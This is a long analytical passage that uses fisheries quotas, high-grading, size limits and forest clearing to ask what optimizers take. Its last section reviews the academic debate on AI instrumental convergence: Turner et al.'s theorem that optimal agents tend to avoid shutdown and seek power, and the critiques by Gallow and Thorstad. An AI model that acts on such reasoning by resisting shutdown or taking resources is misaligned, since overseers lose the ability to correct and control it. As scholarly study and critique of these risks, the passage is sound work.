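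Fishing doesn't always favour early maturity. *Reaction norm analysis reveals rapid shifts toward delayed maturation* reports that harvested yellow perch in Lake Erie shifted towards maturing later. The direction of the shift depends on which sizes and ages face the most danger. If young adults are at greater risk than older ones, for example, a fish may do better by growing past the dangerous size before it breeds.

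### How fast is it, and does it matter to managers?

Audzijonyte and colleagues compared 75 rates of evolution from models with 147 rates of change measured in wild stocks. Under heavy fishing (a fishing mortality of 0.5 to 1.0 a year), traits changed by an average of 0.25% a year in the models and 1.1% a year in the wild. Over 50 years, these rates compound to changes of about 12% and about 42%.

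Part of the gap is probably plastic change, which the wild measurements include and the models don't. The models may also underestimate selection, for instance because they leave out the fact that bold fish are more likely to get caught. In both sets of data, traits changed faster where fishing was heavier, which supports the view that fishing causes some of the change. But the averages are probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no change, and the comparison had to exclude the few results of exactly zero.

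The breeder's equation gives a figure similar to the models'. The average age at maturity falls by 0.155 years per generation, or about 0.4% a year if fish mature at age 5 on average and a generation lasts eight years.

Audzijonyte and colleagues describe a disagreement among biologists about whether this is fast enough for managers to worry about. Jørgensen and colleagues, writing in 2007, reported changes of 20% to 30% over periods of 13 to 125 years and wanted fisheries managers to assess evolutionary effects routinely. Andersen and Brander replied in 2009 that evolution proceeds at only 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and that it is more urgent to stop overfishing from directly shrinking stocks. Hilborn and Minte-Vera found no sign of reduced growth across 73 commercial stocks, although faster growth in thinned-out stocks could have hidden a genetic decline.

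Andersen and Brander's priority makes sense for most quota decisions. A stock can lose half its fish in a few years, while a trait that changes by 0.25% a year changes by only about 1%. The slow change matters more for rebuilding a stock or fishing it for generations, because it builds up unnoticed and may take decades to reverse. Much of the remedy is the same for both problems, since lighter fishing rebuilds the stock and weakens the selection.

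The two concerns lead to different advice on size limits. Many fisheries set a minimum size, which lets young fish breed before they can legally be kept but directs the catch at large ones. Stony Brook University reports that Conover wanted managers to rethink their reliance on this rule and set up no-fishing reserves. Protecting large fish as well as small ones, as Barnett and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would also reduce selection against growth. But Lake Malombe suggests that changing which sizes people catch isn't enough if they still catch too many, because a fish that is unlikely to survive another year does best by breeding early.

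## What happens when a rule limits the harvest but counts the wrong thing?

The most direct remedy for overfishing is a quota, which for commercial fleets is usually a limit on the tonnes a boat may land in a year. Iceland manages its cod with *individual transferable quotas*, which give each owner a share of the national total and let owners trade. Trading puts a price on the weight of fish landed, but not on their age, their eggs or their knowledge of a migration route, nor on any fish that a crew kills but doesn't land.

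This makes *high-grading* possible: filling a limited quota with the most valuable fish and throwing back the rest. Suppose a boat has a quota of 1,000 kilograms, and each haul of its net brings up 60 kilograms of small cod and 40 kilograms of large cod. If the crew lands everything, it fills the quota in 10 hauls. If large cod sell for more per kilogram, the crew may keep only those and make 25 hauls to fill the same quota.

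| What the crew does | Small cod killed | Large cod killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands everything | 600 kg | 400 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Discards small cod, which die | 1,500 kg | 1,000 kg | 2,500 kg |
| Discards small cod, which survive | 0 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg |

High-grading kills two and a half times as many large cod whether or not the discarded small ones survive. Most of them probably die, since *High-Grading in a Quota-Regulated Fishery* (Kristofersson and Rickertsen, 2005) describes the death rate of discarded fish as high. If each haul is a fair sample of the fish on the ground, the take-value covariance is zero in the first two rows. The crew that throws back dead fish does much more damage, but it kills large and small fish in proportion to their numbers. In the last row, where the discarded fish survive, the boat kills no more than its quota, and every fish it kills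 is large. Better survival of discarded fish therefore helps the stock but makes the harvest more selective.

### When does it pay to throw a fish back?

The economist Ragnar Arnason modelled this choice in *On Catch Discarding in Fisheries* (1994), and Sabuncu (1999), in *Discarding Fish at Sea*, set out the model for Iceland's fisheries ministry. Without quotas, a crew gains by discarding a fish if, per kilo,

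sale price + cost of discarding < cost of landing.

The cost of landing includes gutting and storage. Some discarding under this rule makes economic sense for society too, because a fish can be worth less than the work of bringing it ashore. Transferable quotas change the condition to

sale price + cost of discarding < cost of landing + quota price.

The owner counts the quota price because every kilo landed uses up a kilo of quota that the owner could have sold. Strictly, the owner should also count the harm that discarding does to the boat's own future catches, but this is small when many boats share a stock. The quota price per kilo is the same for small and large cod, so it removes a much larger share of the profit on small cod.

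Icelandic prices from 1998 to 2001 nearly made it worthwhile for crews to discard small cod. Kristofersson and Rickertsen report that long-line boats could expect about 106 krónur a kilo for cod under 2 kilograms and 151 for cod over 3.5 kilograms, while quota cost about 105. After paying for quota, crews had about 1 króna a kilo left to cover the cost of landing small cod, and 46 for large cod. Only the expected penalty for discarding, which is illegal in Iceland, gave them much reason to keep the small ones.

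A full hold can have the same effect. The crew must discard one fish to make room for another, so the total landed stays the same and the quota price doesn't affect the decision. Discarding is profitable if the average price of a fresh catch exceeds the price of the discarded fish plus the costs of discarding it and catching its replacement. Anderson (1994), in *An Economic Analysis of Highgrading in ITQ Fisheries Regulation Programs*, argues that high-grading can be efficient when the limit is physical, like the size of a hold, but is an unfortunate side effect when the limit is a quota.

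Crews can also avoid catching small fish by changing their gear, fishing ground or season. In Sabuncu's example, a rising quota price leads a crew to avoid 70% of small fish instead of 50%, and to discard 60% of those it still catches instead of 40%. Discards fall slightly, from 20% to 18% of the small fish an unselective boat would have caught. If all the discards die, the number of small fish killed falls by much more, from 50% to 30%, so large fish make up a larger share of the kill.

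### How much high-grading happens in Iceland?

The earliest Icelandic estimates compared the lengths of cod that inspectors measured at sea with the lengths of cod sold ashore. In one comparison that Sabuncu describes, bottom trawlers seemed to have thrown back nearly all the cod under 50 cm that they caught. Arnason objected that the landings came from an auction network that handled only 5% to 7% of Iceland's cod and received unusually large fish. Another analysis found a similar gap between catches and landings in 1989, before Iceland had fully adopted transferable quotas, so quotas can't have been the only cause.

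Kristofersson and Rickertsen instead used prices to look for high-grading. If crews land everything they catch, a change in prices may affect how much they fish, but landings of every size should rise or fall in proportion. The economists tested this on 141 weeks of auction data covering 77,000 tonnes of cod. On boats using nets, a 1% rise in the price of large cod was associated with a 7% fall in landings of small cod, which suggests that crews were throwing small fish back to make room for large ones.

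Estimated discards were modest, at 4.7% of landings by weight for net boats and 2.7% for long-line boats. These figures are somewhat higher than the 3% and 1% that Iceland's marine institute had estimated from fish lengths. They may be too high, because the method assumes that a crew can't change the mix of sizes it catches once it has chosen its gear.

Crews can still be highly selective about which fish they keep when total discards are low. By the same estimates, net boats discarded seven or eight of every ten small cod they caught, while long-line boats discarded one or two in ten. The total stayed low because nets caught few small cod. How much a crew discards therefore depends heavily on how selective its gear already is.

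It is less clear that the quota caused the discarding. In their 2005 paper, Kristofersson and Rickertsen found that quota prices affected discards on net boats but not on long-line boats. They also found that oil prices affected discards. The model predicts this for boats with full holds, because oil is a large part of the cost of catching a replacement. The later version, *Highgrading in Quota-Regulated Fisheries* (Kristofersson and Rickertsen, 2007), reports high-grading at the same rates but no evidence that quota prices caused it.

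More recent evidence is mixed. Runolfsson and Kristofersson, in *Discards and high-grading in the Icelandic ITQ system*, compared catches sampled by onboard observers with landings from similar trips without observers. They found more frequent discarding but no increase in the volume discarded. In 2021 Iceland's Directorate of Fisheries began watching boats with drones. By November it had detected more than 140 discard cases, up from around ten a year, according to FiskerForum, a fishing industry news site.

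Drones count offences rather than tonnes of fish, so the jump in recorded offences is better evidence of how much the older monitoring missed than of how many fish died. Hafstað (2022) reports in *Extensive Discarding Observed With Use of Drones* that every boat observed in a week of flights over the lumpfish fishery was discarding fish, and that the discards included large spawning cod. Crews may have discarded these cod because a boat with little or no cod quota has to pay for the right to land a cod of any size. That is a likelier reason than ordinary high-grading, in which crews keep their most valuable fish. If so, the limit on cod led crews fishing for lumpfish to waste some of the best breeding cod.

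### Do discard bans help?

Until 2014, European Union regulations required boats to discard fish that were over quota or under the minimum size, as Sigurðardóttir (2014) explains in *How can discards in European fisheries be managed*. The EU then phased in a ban on discarding between 2015 and 2019.

A ban deters discarding only as far as crews expect to be caught. Alongside its ban, Iceland lets boats land some fish without using quota if the proceeds go to a public fund, according to the 2026 cod assessment by its Marine and Freshwater Research Institute. A crew that earns nothing from such a fish still has to handle it, so throwing it back remains slightly cheaper. But the expected fine now only has to exceed the cost of handling. Without this option, it would also have to cover any amount by which the quota price exceeded the price of the fish.

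Kristofersson and Rickertsen credit the ban with keeping discards low, but their data all come from years when it was in force, so they had no period without a ban for comparison.

Landings alone can't show how well the ban works today. Cod landed in Iceland have become larger over the past decade. High-grading would have this effect, but so would lighter fishing, because it lets more cod grow old. The institute thinks lighter fishing is probably why the catch has become older.

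### Minimum sizes and harvest slots

A minimum size limit restricts the catch by length instead of weight. Managers like it because it gives young fish time to grow before they are caught. Suppose 1,000 young fish have a natural mortality rate of 0.2 and are not fished. At age 3, 549 are alive, and if each weighs 1 kilogram, they weigh 549 kilograms together. At age 6, 301 fish of 4 kilograms weigh about 1,200 kilograms. By age 15, only 50 are left, and at 11 kilograms each they weigh about 550 kilograms. Someone who wants only to maximize the weight of the catch would leave the young fish alone and catch the rest when their total weight is near its peak.

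*Optimal harvesting of a continuously age-structured population with density dependence* (2025) extends this reasoning to a fleet that can fish extremely fast. The policy with the highest yield then appears to be to take every fish above a certain length and none below it. Raising the maximum fishing rate from the natural death rate to five times that rate increases the best possible yield by 32%, but raising it to thirty times the natural death rate adds less than 2% more. That last small increase in yield therefore requires removing almost all the large fish that remain in the stock.

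A *harvest slot* adds a maximum size to the minimum, so anglers or fleets may keep only medium-sized fish. *The capability of harvestable slot-length limit regulation* (Tiainen, Olin and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in four small Finnish lakes that compared a 40 cm minimum for pike with a slot from 40 to 64.9 cm. Pike of 65 cm or more disappeared within four years in the lakes with only the minimum, but some remained in the slot lakes. That is a large difference in a short time, though the sample is small.

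A harvest slot protects large fish only if some fish live long enough to outgrow it. Suppose fishing mortality inside the slot is 0.4 a year. Of the fish that would survive without fishing, 30% still survive if they outgrow the slot in three years, but only 9% if they take six. Tiainen and colleagues therefore warn that where growth is slow and fishing is intense, large pike may decline even under a slot.

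In models, harvest slots reduce yield only slightly. Ahrens, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Saving large fish through harvest slots outperforms the classical minimum-length limit*, simulated a pike population under many combinations of size limits. Minimum sizes often gave the highest yield by weight, but slots could reach at least 95% of that yield and usually let people take more fish. Slots also gave the best compromise across several goals scored together, such as yield, number of fish caught and number of trophy fish.

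The extra eggs of large females give only limited support for slots. In Ahrens and colleagues' model, those eggs hardly changed the best size limits unless reproduction rose very steeply with weight. They also note that a minimum size should already protect the supply of young fish if few released fish die and the limit is above the size at which fish mature. A slot mainly adds large fish, which matters most to people who value them for reasons other than their eggs. In an earlier pike model by Arlinghaus et al., mothers had somewhat larger effects on the early survival of their young. Ignoring these effects could lead to overestimates of up to 17% for the spawning stock and 11% for the harvest.

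Some models are less favourable. *Eco‐evolutionary responses to recreational fishing under different harvest regulations* (2018) simulated trout that could evolve, and found that maximum size limits helped less than expected, possibly because even the strictest limits spared only 20% to 30% of the largest trout. According to the same paper, slots in an earlier model by Gwinn, Allen and colleagues (2015), *Rethinking length‐based fisheries regulations*, increased the number of fish harvested but reduced the yield by weight and the size of the fish taken home.

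Size limits also affect how fish evolve. A minimum size favours slow growth, but a slot can favour fast growth, because a fish that grows quickly spends less time at legal sizes. In earlier models cited in the trout paper, slots altered selection on growth and on size at maturity.

Anglers may like the results of a slot more than the rule itself. Wozniak (2026), in *Statewide Northern Pike Response to Minnesota's 2018 Regulation Change*, reports that about two-thirds of anglers surveyed in north-central Minnesota supported rules meant to produce bigger pike. Such rules require people to keep small pike and release large ones, but many anglers don't want to keep the small ones. Leaving small pike in the water can be a problem because crowded fish may grow slowly. In Ahrens and colleagues' model, when growth depended strongly on crowding, the catch of trophy fish was highest with some harvest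 rather than none.

### Spreading the catch across all sizes

*Balanced harvesting* goes further and spreads fishing across species and sizes in proportion to how fast each produces new biomass. Young fish usually grow faster for their size, so this generally means catching more young fish and fewer old ones. Supporters argue that it would keep the mix of sizes closer to its natural state. Critics object that it would kill many fish before they breed, that small fish often sell for little, and that fleets can't measure how productive every size is or aim their nets that precisely.

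Even a perfectly executed balanced harvest would thin out the old fish most, because they have been exposed to fishing the longest. Suppose fishing mortality is 0.2 a year up to age 5 and 0.05 after that. Fishing then cuts the number of 5-year-olds by 63% and the number of 15-year-olds by 78%. A constant 0.2 would cut the number of 15-year-olds by 95%, so the balanced harvest spares more old fish, but it doesn't preserve the natural age structure. Lake Malombe, where fine-meshed nets took fish of every size, isn't a fair test of balanced harvest, because fishing there was also very heavy and nobody matched it to productivity.

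### What should a limit count?

A limit makes whatever it counts scarce, so fishers earn the most by taking the fish worth the most per unit counted. If losing those fish also does the most harm to the stock, a limit can reduce the total catch while concentrating it on them. Anyone setting an impact budget for an AI system also has to choose what to count.

The Icelandic prices show roughly how much the choice matters. At those prices, a 1.5-kilogram cod fetches 106 krónur a kilo and a 6-kilogram cod fetches 151. If both are breeding females, the cod exponent of 1.33 implies that the large one produces about 6.3 times as much egg energy. The table shows what the crew earns per unit of quota used, before costs.

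| What the quota counts | Small cod | Large cod | Large relative to small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fish | 159 krónur | 907 krónur | 5.7 |
| Kilograms | 106 krónur | 151 krónur | 1.4 |
| Egg energy (small cod = 1) | 159 krónur | 144 krónur | 0.9 |

A limit on the number of fish, like the daily bag limits many anglers face, creates the strongest incentive to take only large ones. A limit on weight weakens that incentive, and a limit on egg energy creates a slight incentive to take smaller fish instead. All three limits could allow the same total catch by weight.

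Managers could approximate an egg quota by deducting more quota per kilo for larger fish, or by setting separate quotas for each size, which Jensen and Vestergaard (2002) mention as a way to reduce discarding. Sabuncu considers separate quotas impractical. There could be many size grades, the market for each might have few buyers and sellers, and enforcement could cost too much. A finer unit doesn't help if it applies only to landings. Under an egg quota, a crew would have a slight reason to throw back the large cod instead of the small one, and if the large cod was already dead, its eggs would be lost without counting against the quota.

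## When does an optimizer spare or improve what its objective ignores?

Icelandic crews have reason to prefer large cod because buyers pay more for them. But where the most valuable things are expensive to reach or sell for little, people seeking profit take other things instead. This is the simplest objection to the idea that optimizers take the best first, and evidence from both fishing and forest clearing supports it.

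### Cheap before valuable

In the late 1990s the biologist Daniel Pauly reported that the world's catch contained more and more species from low in the food web. Many people assumed that fleets had started with top predators such as tuna and halibut, because these were worth the most, and moved down the food web as the predators ran out. That would have been a clear case of the across-features claim.

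Sethi, Branch and Watson (2010), in *Global fishery development patterns are driven by profit but not trophic level*, tested this assumption with catch and price data from 1950 onwards. They found no correlation between a species' trophic level and the year its fishery developed. Fleets began with big, high-priced species that live in shallow water and yield large catches, then expanded to less desirable ones.

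According to the University of Washington's *Industry fishing for profits not predators* (2010), shallow water is cheap to fish, so a species there can be profitable even at a modest price. Species from the lowest trophic levels, such as shrimp and abalone, sold on average for 25% more than the predators at the highest levels. Alaska pollock is cheap and not high in the food web, but it is so abundant that it supports a very valuable fishery.

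This is good evidence that commercial fleets, unlike the Swedish anglers, don't seek out predators as such. It is weaker evidence that fleets spare valuable species, because they did favour large ones. *Fish market prices drive overfishing of the 'big ones'* also reports that larger species sell for more per kilogram, while price is unrelated to trophic level or to vulnerability to fishing. So the take-value covariance across species may be near zero if people value a species for its place in the food web, and positive if they value it for its size. The dates show only when fleets began fishing a species, not how much of it they removed.

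The order mattered less over time. The revenue expected from newly developed fisheries fell by 95% between 1951 and 1999, because fleets had already reached nearly all the species that offered large catches or high value.

### Forests near roads

The effect of cost is easier to see on land, where satellites record both what people clear and what they leave. Barber, Cochrane and colleagues (2014), in *Roads, deforestation, and the mitigating effect of protected areas in the Amazon*, combined maps of 264,000 km of roads in the Brazilian Amazon, most of them unofficial, with records of clearing up to 2006. About 95% of the clearing lay within 5.5 km of a road or 1 km of a navigable river, a zone that covers only 35% of the region. By their figures, people had cleared about 38% of the forest inside that zone and roughly 1% of the forest outside it.

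The pattern also holds outside Brazil. *What Drives and Stops Deforestation, Reforestation, and Forest Degradation?* (Busch and Ferretti-Gallon, 2023) pooled 320 studies and found that deforestation is consistently associated with easier access, which depends on slope and elevation as well as roads. *Ghost roads and the destruction of Asia-Pacific tropical forests* (Engert, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) tested 38 possible predictors of forest loss on Borneo, Sumatra and New Guinea and found that road density was by far the strongest.

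People choose where to build roads, so a road may partly be a sign that somebody already wanted the land. Engert, Souza and colleagues (2025) found in *Road expansion risk predicts future hotspots of tropical deforestation* that people tend to build roads on dry, flat land near rivers. These features don't include ecological value, but flat land could still hold more or fewer species than steep land, so we need to measure ecological value to know the sign of its covariance with road building.

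Song, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Annual Carbon Emissions from Deforestation in the Amazon Basin*, measured the carbon stored in the forest. Forest cleared after 2005 had held 130 tonnes of carbon per hectare on average, while the forest still standing in 2010 held 144. Clearing therefore removed about a tenth less carbon than random clearing of the same area would have, so the covariance between clearing and carbon is slightly negative. The result might be different for species.

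The result might also have been different a few years later. Between 2005 and 2010, the carbon density of newly cleared forest rose by 7 tonnes per hectare each year. If the rise was steady, by 2010 newly cleared forest held just under 150 tonnes per hectare, slightly more than the average for the remaining forest. Song and colleagues suggest that in Brazil, after more than 40 years of clearing, little forest was left on the southeastern edge, so clearing moved into the denser interior. (In Bolivia the density fell, as people cleared more of the sparse Chaco forest.) Remoteness may protect the densest forest only while there is other forest that is easier to reach.

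### What a single owner protects

An optimizer also has reason to protect anything its future score depends on. Ownership partly determines whether a fisher's future income depends on the fish left in the sea. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no *economic rent*, the surplus over costs that the owner of good farmland can collect. Under *open access*, where anyone may fish, a crew that leaves a fish to grow will probably lose it to another boat. New boats keep joining until there is no profit left.

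A small model shows the difference an owner makes. Suppose an unfished stock weighs 1,000 tonnes, and a stock of S tonnes grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S/1,000) tonnes a year. Each boat catches 1% of the stock a year, and its yearly running cost equals the price of 2 tonnes of fish. The table shows where the stock settles under three arrangements, with profit measured in tonnes of fish.

| Arrangement | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch | Yearly profit |
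|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | 0 |
| Manager who wants the largest steady catch | 20 | 500 | 100 | 60 |
| Owner who wants the largest steady profit | 16 | 600 | 96 | 64 |

The owner leaves three times as many fish in the water as remain under open access. The owner even leaves more than the manager who maximizes the catch, because fish are cheaper to catch when they are plentiful. Neither the owner nor the manager needs to care about fish for their own sake to leave some in the water.

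### Do catch shares prevent collapse?

Few fisheries have a single owner, but transferable quotas give each holder a stake in the future catch. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted such quotas by 2003. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest catch so far. By 2003, fisheries with transferable quotas were about half as likely as the others to be collapsed.

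The fisheries that adopted quotas may have been in better shape to begin with. They were concentrated in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore compared them with fisheries matched by ecosystem, genus or species. Each additional year under quotas reduced the probability of collapse by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, roughly enough to cancel the yearly rise of 0.54 points in fisheries without quotas.

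Catches are an imperfect measure of a fish stock because they can also fall when regulators cut a quota or buyers lose interest. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the stock itself would be better, but no systematic worldwide data existed. They think their catch-based measure overstates the number of collapses, which would make a benefit harder to detect.

A more serious problem is that transferable quotas come with a scientifically determined limit on the total catch. If many of the comparison fisheries had no such limit, or didn't enforce it, then the limit, rather than ownership, explains some of the improvement. Matching fisheries by species or ecosystem doesn't correct for this.

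Quota holders are also very different from a single owner. Someone with 2% of the quota gets only about 2% of the future benefit from leaving a fish in the water, which is one reason a quota can still lead to high-grading. The study is good evidence that quota systems as a whole reduce collapse, but weaker evidence that owners look after fish because they own them.

### When it pays an owner to liquidate

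The owner in the model wants the largest steady profit and ignores interest. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that an owner who wants only money may sell the whole stock, even with no rival boats, if other investments grow faster than the fish. For example, if a stock can grow by at most 3% a year and other investments return 7%, an owner who sells fish worth 100 today and invests the proceeds will have 107 in a year. Fish left in the sea will be worth at most 103. After 20 years, the invested money will have grown to 387 and the fish to at most 181.

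Rising prices can make it more profitable to leave fish in the sea than to catch them now. If the price goes up by 5% a year, fish left in the sea are worth about 108 after a year, and the owner earns more by waiting. The owner keeps the stock when its growth and the rise in its price together exceed the return available elsewhere.

This calculation puts slow-growing resources at the most risk. Clark concluded that it could be profitable to hunt blue whales until too few remained to be worth hunting, because their numbers recover so slowly. Slow-growing resources often have value that takes a long time to build up, as in old rockfish or old-growth forest. In such cases, an owner has the strongest financial reason to liquidate what would take longest to replace.

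The cost of catching the last fish partly protects a stock. In the model, a boat loses money once the stock falls below 200 tonnes, so even a very impatient owner would stop there, but open access would leave the same amount. Costello and colleagues consider liquidation theoretically possible for extremely slow-growing species but rare in practice. They cite a study that found that, under reasonable assumptions, extinction is not the most profitable policy and the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest catch.

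Whether an owner spares a stock also depends on its initial size. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied owners whose profit is not proportional to the harvest, as when a glut lowers the price. They showed that when the interest rate exceeds the stock's growth potential, extinction is the owner's best policy only if the stock starts out small. A slow-growing species that people have already depleted is therefore in more danger from its owner than one that is still abundant.

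### Which fish would an owner keep?

The same arithmetic applies to the fish within a stock. In the earlier example of a minimum size limit, the combined weight of a group of young fish rises by about 30% a year between ages 3 and 6, then falls by an average of about 8% a year until age 15. An owner who can earn 7% a year elsewhere has reason to leave the young fish alone and catch the older ones.

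An owner has a reason to spare some old fish for their eggs, but it is a weak one where better survival of the young makes up for most of the lost eggs. An owner may therefore take far fewer fish than an open-access fleet would and still take the large ones at the highest rate. Ownership reduces the total loss, but the covariance between take and value can stay positive.

Ownership also protects only the fish that the owner will sell and whatever those fish depend on. Owning the right to catch halibut adds the future of the halibut to the owner's objective, but the owner still gains nothing by sparing seabirds, or seabed corals that halibut don't need for food or shelter.

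### Features that rise with the objective

The birds and corals may still benefit by accident. In the model, the single owner saves money by running 16 boats, where open access would have 32. If each boat does the same damage to the seabed, this halves the damage.

Carbon storage in protected forests is a documented example of such a by-product. Strictly protected areas in the Brazilian Amazon exist mainly to conserve biodiversity. By 2006, according to Barber and colleagues, people had cleared 4.1% of the accessible forest in the federally run areas, compared with 43.6% of accessible forest that had no protection. An agency that pursued only biodiversity would also have kept the carbon in those trees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply here because a standing tree can both store carbon and shelter animals.

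The raw comparison probably overstates the benefit, because governments often protect steep or unproductive land that few people would have cleared anyway. When Engert and colleagues compared matched sites on Borneo, Sumatra and New Guinea, road density was still more than twice as high outside protected areas as inside. But after they accounted for roads, protection changed forest loss by less than 1%. Protection there seems to work mostly by keeping roads out, which makes the forest expensive to clear.

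Protection may also move some of the clearing elsewhere. Barber and colleagues estimate that if total clearing in the Brazilian Amazon were fixed, protected areas would have displaced about 34,500 square kilometres of it onto other land. Clearing that land would then at least partly offset the carbon saved by protection.

An incidental benefit to a feature the objective ignores lasts only while the objective and that feature depend on the same thing. For example, an agency that protects natural forest for its animals also keeps the carbon stored there. But if the agency scored only carbon, it could clear a species-rich woodland that stores little carbon and plant fast-growing trees, which would raise its score while the animals disappeared.

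| Condition | Sign of the take-value covariance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable units cost more to reach | Negative, until the cheap units run out | Amazon clearing in 2005–2010, with forest valued by its carbon |
| Cost and price are unrelated to value | About zero | The order in which new fisheries developed, with species valued by trophic level |
| An owner will profit from the future stock | Often still positive, but the total take is lower | An owner who lets young cod grow and catches the old ones |
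| An owner can earn more elsewhere | Positive if the slowest-growing units are the most valuable | Blue whales, compared with whales that recover faster |
| The feature rises with the objective | Negative if the protected units hold more of it, otherwise about zero | Carbon in forest that a government protects for its wildlife |

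## Do AI systems have reason to take the resources people value most?

A fishing fleet earns nothing from seabed corals, so how many it destroys depends on where the fish are. But having more electricity, money, computing power or access to other people's accounts makes almost any task easier. That is why people value these things, and an AI system could use them for the same reason. It may therefore have the strongest reason to take what people value most, much as a crew that wants heavy fish ends up taking the ones that lay the most eggs.

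### Where the argument comes from

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom thought even a superintelligence that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove any people who might get in its way.

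Turner (2022) argues in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that if designers give such agents the wrong objectives, the agents will compete with people for resources, and "there are only so many resources to go around".

When an AI system uses a kilowatt-hour of electricity, nobody else can use it, but a password still works for its owner after someone copies it. Power isn't always scarce either. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly scarce once agents want different things and won't give way.

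### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument mathematically. In a small decision tree that illustrates the result, an agent can go left, which leads to one end state, or right, which lets it choose among three. The agent stays in its end state forever, so only the reward there matters.

If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four end states are on the right, so going right is optimal three-quarters of the time.

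If the left branch is a shutdown, avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. With 1,000 other end states available, shutdown would be best only once in 1,001 draws. Turner and colleagues give Pac-Man as an example. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's score.

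They define an agent's *power* in a state as roughly the average reward it could get from there across many possible goals. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of three rewards averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a single reward. The right branch therefore gives the agent more power.

For any reward function, the theorem covers every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, so it does not need independent draws. For example, rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1 can go to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the 10 on the right. In general, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many shuffles favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

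It has several other assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, in an environment with finitely many states that it can fully observe.
- It maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards along the way don't count. (A related result allows for impatient agents but needs stricter symmetry in the environment.)
- The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller branch's options, and the agent can really choose among them. If chance picked one of the three end states on the right, going right would be optimal only half the time, provided the rewards are symmetrically distributed.

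The theorem doesn't refer to resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

Keeping options open can even protect things. Turner and colleagues note that an optimal agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because it can't undo the damage. This holds for most reward functions, many of which reward a whole vase and a broken one differently. But the box-moving robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gets the same reward either way, so it has no such reason to be careful.

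### Useful to have, but is it worth pursuing?

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying takes a lot of time and usually fails. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would take longer if it gathered resources first.

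Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires to see what holds for agents in general. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one. A bias appears when it makes choices in sequence. Suppose it sees one prize a day for ten days and can take only one. If its desires for the prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, it will wait on the first day nine times in ten, because the first prize is the best only one time in ten. The reasoning is the same as in the decision tree.

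Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that random goals tend to favour having more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, because having more choices is not the same as being safe or rich. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. The bias towards later choices then favours playing.

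This doesn't show that AI systems would leave resources alone. More computing power usually widens what an agent can do later, and when it does, the bias Gallow accepts would favour acquiring it. But whether more of a resource has this effect depends on the resource and the situation.

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Their objection matters less for resources, which can help an agent whether or not its goals stay the same.

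### Do random goals tell us about trained systems?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions what counting goals can show. In one example, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If we replace the single end state on the left of the small tree with ten of these states, there are still three end states on the right, so going left is now optimal ten times in thirteen.

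Thorstad sees two possible responses, both awkward for the theorem's supporters. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because counting one flock is much like counting another, then we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states. The second response seems right. The calculation treats the ten states as ten independent chances of a high reward, but few goals would distinguish between them. We then have to ask whether the three states on the right differ enough to count separately.

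He also points out that shuffled goals may not be goals an agent could easily have had. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Adding more crimes to the list increases the number of shuffled value systems that favour a crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one. Training likewise doesn't choose an AI system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

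Turner's 2022 thesis, which also proposes a side-effect measure called attainable utility preservation, partly addresses these limits. It extends the results from optimal agents to many *retargetable* decision procedures, which can be directed at different goals by changing their settings. Useful training methods are often retargetable. The thesis also shows that a greater share of settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. But this result still only counts settings, without showing which ones training will produce.

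Thorstad's evidence about language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and the model answered no. This shows the model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it, but we can infer much less from it about what an agent will do when it has a task, tools and a shortage of computing power.

We can argue that a particular AI system would benefit from a resource without assuming that its goal is random. For example, if we know that an agent's task is to run as many simulations as possible, we know that computing power will help. The theorem matters most when we don't know the goal.

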